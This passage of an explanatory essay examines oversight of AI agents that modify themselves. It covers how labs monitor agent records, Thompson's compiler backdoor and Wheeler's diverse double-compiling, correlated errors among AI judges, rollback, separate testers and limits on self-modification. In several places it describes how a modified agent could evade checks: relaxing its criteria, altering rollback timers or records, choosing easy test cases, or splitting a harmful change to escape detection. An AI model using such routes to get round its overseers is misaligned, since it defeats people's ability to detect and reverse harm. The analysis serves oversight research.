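Models also do much of the monitoring. The monitor that detected the September incident at OpenAI, and that can signal Control Room to stop a training run, is itself a model. At Anthropic, a monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flags one or two records in every thousand. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. People see about one in every one to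 two million of them through this route.

Having people read only the 50 records the system flags may be a sensible use of their time if it picks the right 50. People could check its choices by reading records it did not flag, but this would find only common failures. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 3,000 randomly chosen records would still not rule out a failure that occurred in almost one record in a thousand, or nearly 50,000 times a week among 50 million.

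People at these companies still make the important decisions. They choose the research problems, set the standards for release and can stop a run. OpenAI's two pauses show that they sometimes use that power even when it requires a considerable sacrifice. AI can also improve the evidence they rely on. Anthropic's engineers had missed the bugs behind past incidents on its website, and the company found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of them.

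People can refuse a change only if they have a reason to doubt it or a rule that makes refusal the default. As models do more of the testing, more of those reasons have to come from models. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than people can read it, so companies will be under pressure to hand over more of the review too. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* quotes OpenAI as saying that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. OpenAI also values an automated researcher partly because it could work on safety, which would mean that AI produces more of the evidence about its successors.

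Judging how much control people have kept requires more than knowing the share of work that AI leads. It would be more useful to know how often people checked a model's evidence about its successor by some other means, and how often that changed their decision.

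## Which safeguards remain, and what does each depend on?

An agent without a regulator still has safeguards. Each partly replaces a drug trial's unaffected tester, fixed comparator or outside authority, but most depend on something a later modification could damage.

### A fault that leaves no trace

A tester that has missed a fault will probably miss it again, so the agent could ask a second tester. Programmers use this idea to check compilers. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary, the file of instructions that a computer runs. Programmers usually use the current version of a compiler to compile the source code of the next version.

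Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can pass on something that its source code doesn't contain. In the C programming language, "\v" stands for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. To add "\v" to a compiler, a programmer first writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and builds a new binary. That binary translates "\v" as 11, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number is no longer in the source, but every later version inherits it. If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, every later version would inherit the error, and nobody could find it by reading the source.

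Thompson did something similar on purpose. One addition to the compiler made it insert a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Another made it insert both additions whenever it compiled a compiler. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and each new compiler binary would still contain them. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that another group at Bell Labs used the altered compiler and never noticed.

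An honest agent could pass on a mistake in a similar way. The written rule for its quicker check doesn't define "plausible", so each version relies on its own sense of the word. If one version finds too many conclusions plausible, it will tend to approve successors that do the same, even though the written rule remains unchanged.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Wheeler's paper describes a way to expose such faults, called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose a programmer has a suspect compiler, A, and its source code.

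1. The programmer compiles A's source with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, something varies between runs, such as a date stored in the file, and the programmer has to fix that before going on.
2. The programmer compiles the same source with an unrelated compiler, T. The resulting binary will look different from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as A's source specifies.
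3. The programmer uses this new binary to compile A's source once more. The output should match A bit for bit.

Step 3 works because the new binary should do exactly what A does when given the same source. A doesn't run in steps 2 or 3, so nothing hidden in it can affect the result. In the mistyped-number example, T would translate "\v" as 11 while A would contain 12, so the two files would differ.

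T can be slow and can even have hidden faults, as long as they don't affect this result in the same way as A's. It must also interpret the source as A does. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small compiler called tcc, using the widely used gcc as T. An older version of A can serve as T, but the test is weaker because both versions may have inherited the same fault. A frozen copy of an agent is a weaker check for the same reason.

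A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source, which may be wrong. The agent could use the method on parts of itself that are ordinary programs, including the code that runs its quicker check. This would show that the agent was running the check it had written down, but not that the check was a good idea.

The comparison in step 3 can be exact because A's source determines what the output should be. Nothing comparable determines whether a set of test arguments is varied enough or a five-year plan is wise, and whether two testers agree on such questions doesn't reliably show whether they are good testers. Even for compilers, Wheeler warns that it is extremely difficult to show that two different binaries behave identically if someone may have tampered with one. For judgements, the agent can only measure how often its testers make the same mistakes.

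### How much does a second tester help?

Suppose that two testers each miss 5% of harmful changes, and the agent adopts a change only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

But if the second tester also misses 60% of the changes that the first one missed, together they miss

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%.

Of 1,000 harmful changes, one tester would accept 50. The independent pair would accept two or three, and the pair with shared mistakes 30. When mistakes are shared, the second tester therefore catches only 20 of the 50 harmful changes that the first missed. A second tester also adds false alarms. If each tester wrongly rejects 10% of good changes and these errors are independent, the pair rejects 19%.

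Separate development doesn't make mistakes independent. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The 27 programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together in 1,255 of a million tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times.

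Some parts of the task were hard for everyone. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles as if that were equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do when it is 180 degrees. Two testers with nothing in common could likewise miss the same flaw in an argument because it is hard to see.

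*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Combining programs still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million tests, while groups of three that decided by majority vote averaged 131 failures.

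### Shared mistakes among AI judges

AI judges share many of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. So the 60% in the example above is realistic for leading models.

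If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, a common estimate of how many independent judges they are worth is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The correlation among those three models was 0.56, so by this measure they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google.

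The task in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is closer to the agent's own. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they agreed. The answers counted as correct were those chosen by a majority of 100 people, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements. Better ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

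Adding judges can even make a panel worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick the right answer. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time. These percentages measure how often models agree when they are already wrong, so they can't replace the 60% in the two-tester calculation. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so upgrading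 both testers could make them less independent.

A weaker model can add independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the estimated number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, so an agent that gave each a veto would reject many good changes.

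People may make better second testers for an AI than other AIs do, at least on some tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three AI forecasters, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. To avoid checking a conclusion less carefully because it seems plausible, the agent should look for a tester that doesn't estimate plausibility at all, such as a program that verifies each step by formal rules. Such a program would still have its own weaknesses.

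The agent can measure shared mistakes by giving both testers 1,000 candidates it knows to be harmful and counting how many both miss. A count near 30 is easy to distinguish from one near two or three. Showing that joint mistakes are extremely rare takes far more cases. By the rule of three, three million harmful candidates without a joint miss would show only that the rate was below about one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must be at least that reliable.

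### When rollback works

Rollback partly replaces a regulator's power to withdraw a drug. It requires a frozen copy of the old version, but also someone who detects the harm, has the authority to restore that copy, and can undo what the new version did in the meantime.

If the successor decides whether to roll itself back, the version under suspicion must both detect the problem and choose to act on it. An agent could instead return to the old version 30 days after each change, unless a frozen copy of the old version examined the records and renewed the change.

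Suppose the change is harmful. Given a month's records, the successor would recognise the harm 30% of the time and the predecessor 80% of the time. The harmful change therefore has a 70% chance of staying if the successor decides, but only 20% if the predecessor does. The time limit also helps by making the change expire if nobody reaches a decision, perhaps because the evidence is unclear or the review program has crashed.

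However, the predecessor may reject an improvement it doesn't understand. If it wrongly refuses to renew a good change 10% of the time, and these refusals are independent, only 28% of good changes will survive 12 monthly reviews. Extra reviews don't necessarily catch more harm, because the predecessor may overlook the same problem every month. One or two reviews of different kinds of evidence would probably work better than many identical ones.

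The successor must not be able to alter the timer or the records. Pu and colleagues warn that a system able to change its improvement mechanisms may also change its auditing and rollback procedures. The agent should also avoid adopting further changes during the trial, because otherwise the predecessor would be judging several changes at once by the end of the month.

Reversing the effects of a change can be harder than restoring the old code. Suppose the quicker check accepts an unsound argument that a supplier is reliable. The agent stores a rule to order from that supplier, and later learns a purchasing routine from its own orders. Restoring the old check removes neither the rule nor the routine. More generally, Gong and colleagues note that deleting the source of a fault may leave its effects in whatever the system derived from it, while deleting everything derived from it may also remove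 useful abilities.

The agent can prepare for a rollback by recording which version of the check accepted each conclusion and what later relied on it. After a rollback, it can use the old check to re-examine the conclusions the new version accepted, starting with those that the most depends on. During the trial, the agent can postpone actions it couldn't reverse, such as signing long contracts. But a trial without important contracts can't show how the new version handles them.

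### Criteria fixed before the trial

An outside authority normally sets its standard before it sees the results. An agent can partly do the same with the protocol it writes before each trial. Suppose the agent measures ten independent things that the quicker check doesn't affect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to improve. If the agent chooses its measure after seeing the results, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one that favours the change.

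Hossain and colleagues' work on AI judges shows the value of setting criteria in advance. They had designed methods for handling mistakes that the judges share, and they set three criteria before trying those methods on 11 other tasks involving facts or code. The judges had to be accurate enough, the data had to show a suitable pattern of shared mistakes, and at least one method had to beat a plain majority vote. None of the 11 tasks met all three. Researchers who set their criteria afterwards could have counted meeting one or two as a success.

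A criterion that takes more judgement to apply gives less protection against a change in judgement. For the quicker check, a good criterion would be "reject it if it accepts more than 60 of these 1,000 unsound arguments with plausible conclusions", because a later version of the agent can apply it by counting. Applying "reject it if it is noticeably less careful" would depend on what that version found noticeable.

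Even a precise criterion may measure the wrong thing. Pu and colleagues cite research in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness, measured separately, fell. A fixed criterion can also become outdated. If the agent's new planning method leads it to propose changes to its memory, a protocol that only counts unsound arguments will probably miss any harm those changes cause.

The agent therefore has to revise its criteria sometimes. It can limit the danger by revising them between trials, using the old criteria alongside the new ones for a while, and having someone else approve any change that makes the standard easier to meet. Without that approval, a later version of the agent could relax the criteria.

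### Keeping the tester separate

If a change can't affect the tester, the agent regains something close to an assessor who hasn't taken the drug. The agent could keep its old check as a separate program that the rest of the agent can run but not edit. In the running example, the agent would still use the quicker check for everyday arguments, but it would use the old one for any argument that a modification is safe. The old check could then have caught the flaw in the argument for the harmful planning change.

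The agent can check that the tester is separate from the part being modified by comparing the tester's verdicts on thousands of stored cases before and after a modification. With the same inputs and randomness, every verdict should be identical, so a single difference shows that the modification affected the tester. The agent doesn't need to know the right answers, but it can miss effects that appear only in cases outside the stored set.

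Separating the tester from the component it tests can fail if the two share parts. Wheeler notes that a fault affecting a compiler may lie in the operating system or a library the compiler uses, and recommends checking those too. The agent's tester might similarly use the agent's memory, search engine or planner. If the planner chooses the test cases, a worse planner can choose cases that make it look good, without altering any verdict. The agent could prevent this by drawing cases at random from a stored pool.

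An agent's tester is hardest to separate from the rest of the agent when one neural network both plans and judges, because any change to its weights could affect both. The agent would then need a separate frozen network as its tester, and it would eventually have to upgrade that too. It should at least upgrade the tester and the rest of itself at different times, so that it can distinguish the effects of the two changes.

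### Fewer changes, smaller changes, or none

An agent can also reduce its need for safeguards by changing itself less. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows why even small errors can be dangerous when an agent can rewrite itself.

Their agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and tries to maximise its total future reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by *γ*, which is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. At the start, the agent's choices are imperfect but worth at most *ε* less than the best available.

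The trouble comes from combining that tolerance with the lower value of later rewards. Suppose a modification reduces what the agent can earn from step *t* onwards by an amount *δ*, measured at that step. At the start, the agent values this loss at only *γ*^(*t* − 1) × *δ*. The loss fits within the tolerance as long as

*δ* ≤ *ε* / *γ*^(*t* − 1).

The right-hand side grows exponentially with *t*. If *γ* is 0.99, the agent can earn at most 100 from any point onwards. With *ε* = 0.01, the permitted loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500 and 100 after about 917. The agent could then earn nothing more and still be within its original tolerance, because losses that far ahead hardly counted when it began.

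Errors of knowledge don't grow like this. If an agent always makes the best choice by its own standards but misjudges each step's reward by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 2 of the possible 100, however long it runs, because it won't adopt a modification that looks worse by its nearly correct standards. An agent's skill at choosing changes may therefore matter more for long-term stability than small errors in its beliefs.

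Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case, assuming that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody outside corrects it. They don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. But they doubt that an agent could protect itself just by knowing its own error rate, because its reasoning about that rate would contain the same kind of error. Limiting the number of changes isn't enough in their model either, since one rewrite with a delayed effect could cause the whole loss.

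A limit on changes is more useful if reaching it triggers an outside review. Suppose each proposal has a 1% chance of being harmful and accepted, as at the start of the earlier illustration. Over 20 proposals, the chance of accepting at least one harmful change is about 18%. If the reviewer then repairs any damage to the tester, the tester's errors can't keep compounding, whereas making the agent wait a month before it continues only slows the decline.

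Smaller changes are easier to understand and remove, but the agent should judge their size by what they can affect. Thompson's additions to the compiler needed relatively little code. Replacing an agent's entire French dictionary would change far more text than altering one number in its check, but would probably be much less dangerous. Small losses are also harder to detect than large ones, so dividing a harmful change into 20 pieces could help it escape detection.

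### When should the agent decline?

Suppose a good change brings a benefit *B*, a harmful one does damage *H*, and 20% of proposals are harmful. The tester accepts every good change and misses a share *m* of the harmful ones. Adopting whatever the tester accepts is better on average than changing nothing if

0.8 × *B* > 0.2 × *m* × *H*,

which means that *H* must be less than 4/*m* times *B*.

| Testing | Miss rate | Adopting pays if the damage is less than |
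|---|---|---|
| One badly damaged tester | 50% | 8 times the benefit |
| One good tester | 5% | 80 times the benefit |
| Two good testers with shared mistakes | 3% | 133 times the benefit |
| Two good testers with independent mistakes | 0.25% | 1,600 times the benefit |

If a change harms the agent's French, the damage is limited and easy to reverse, so one good tester may be enough. The damage from a bad change to its check includes every harmful modification that the weakened check later misses, which could easily be hundreds of times the value of the time saved. The agent also may not know its miss rate, and then it can't tell which row of the table applies.

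Declining a change is therefore the better policy when the change affects the tester, the possible damage is large or irreversible, and the agent has no outside cases to measure its mistakes against. It also makes sense when waiting would do little harm and a better tester is likely to be available soon. The agent can often still get part of the benefit, for example by using the quicker check for low-stakes arguments and keeping the old one for contracts and self-modifications.

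Changing nothing is not always safe. If the current check misses half of all unsound arguments, declining a repair leaves a serious fault in place. The agent's work may also change until the old methods no longer suit it. An agent that has good reason to distrust both its current version and its tester needs outside help, because it can't rely on its own judgement to decide whether to change.

### The safeguards side by side

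In the table, "none" means that a safeguard reduces the need for testing instead of supplying something that a drug trial has.

| Safeguard | Missing feature it replaces | What it depends on | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second tester | Unaffected tester | Mistakes that differ from those of the main tester | Both accept the same unsound argument for a plausible conclusion |
| Rollback | Outside power to withdraw a change | Detection, authority and reversible effects | The successor sees nothing wrong, or the damage outlasts the old code's return |
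| Time-limited trial | Outside power to withdraw a change | A sound predecessor, and a timer and records that the successor can't alter | The predecessor blocks an improvement or renews a harm it can't see |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Outside standard | Precise criteria that cover the likely harm | The harm falls outside the criteria, or a later version relaxes them |
| Separate tester | Unaffected tester | No shared parts through which a change can reach the tester | A worse planner chooses easy test cases |
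| Fewer or smaller changes | None | An effective outside check when the agent reaches its limit | Small losses add up, or one small change damages the tester |
| No change | None | A current version that is good enough | The agent keeps a serious fault |
| Anchor | Unaffected tester | Outside answers, and cases that cover the mistakes that matter | The cases are too easy or include too few of the dangerous kind |
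| Comparison with all earlier versions | Fixed comparator | Working frozen copies and a sound way to score them | Old versions do so badly on new work that almost any candidate passes |
| Limited proof | Unaffected tester, for properties the agent can define exactly | True axioms, and enforcement that the successor can't alter | The agent proves that its check finishes on time, but not that it finds flaws |
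| Outside refusal | Outside authority | Real power to refuse, and evidence that doesn't all come from the agent | The reviewer approves a change after reading only the agent's own summary |
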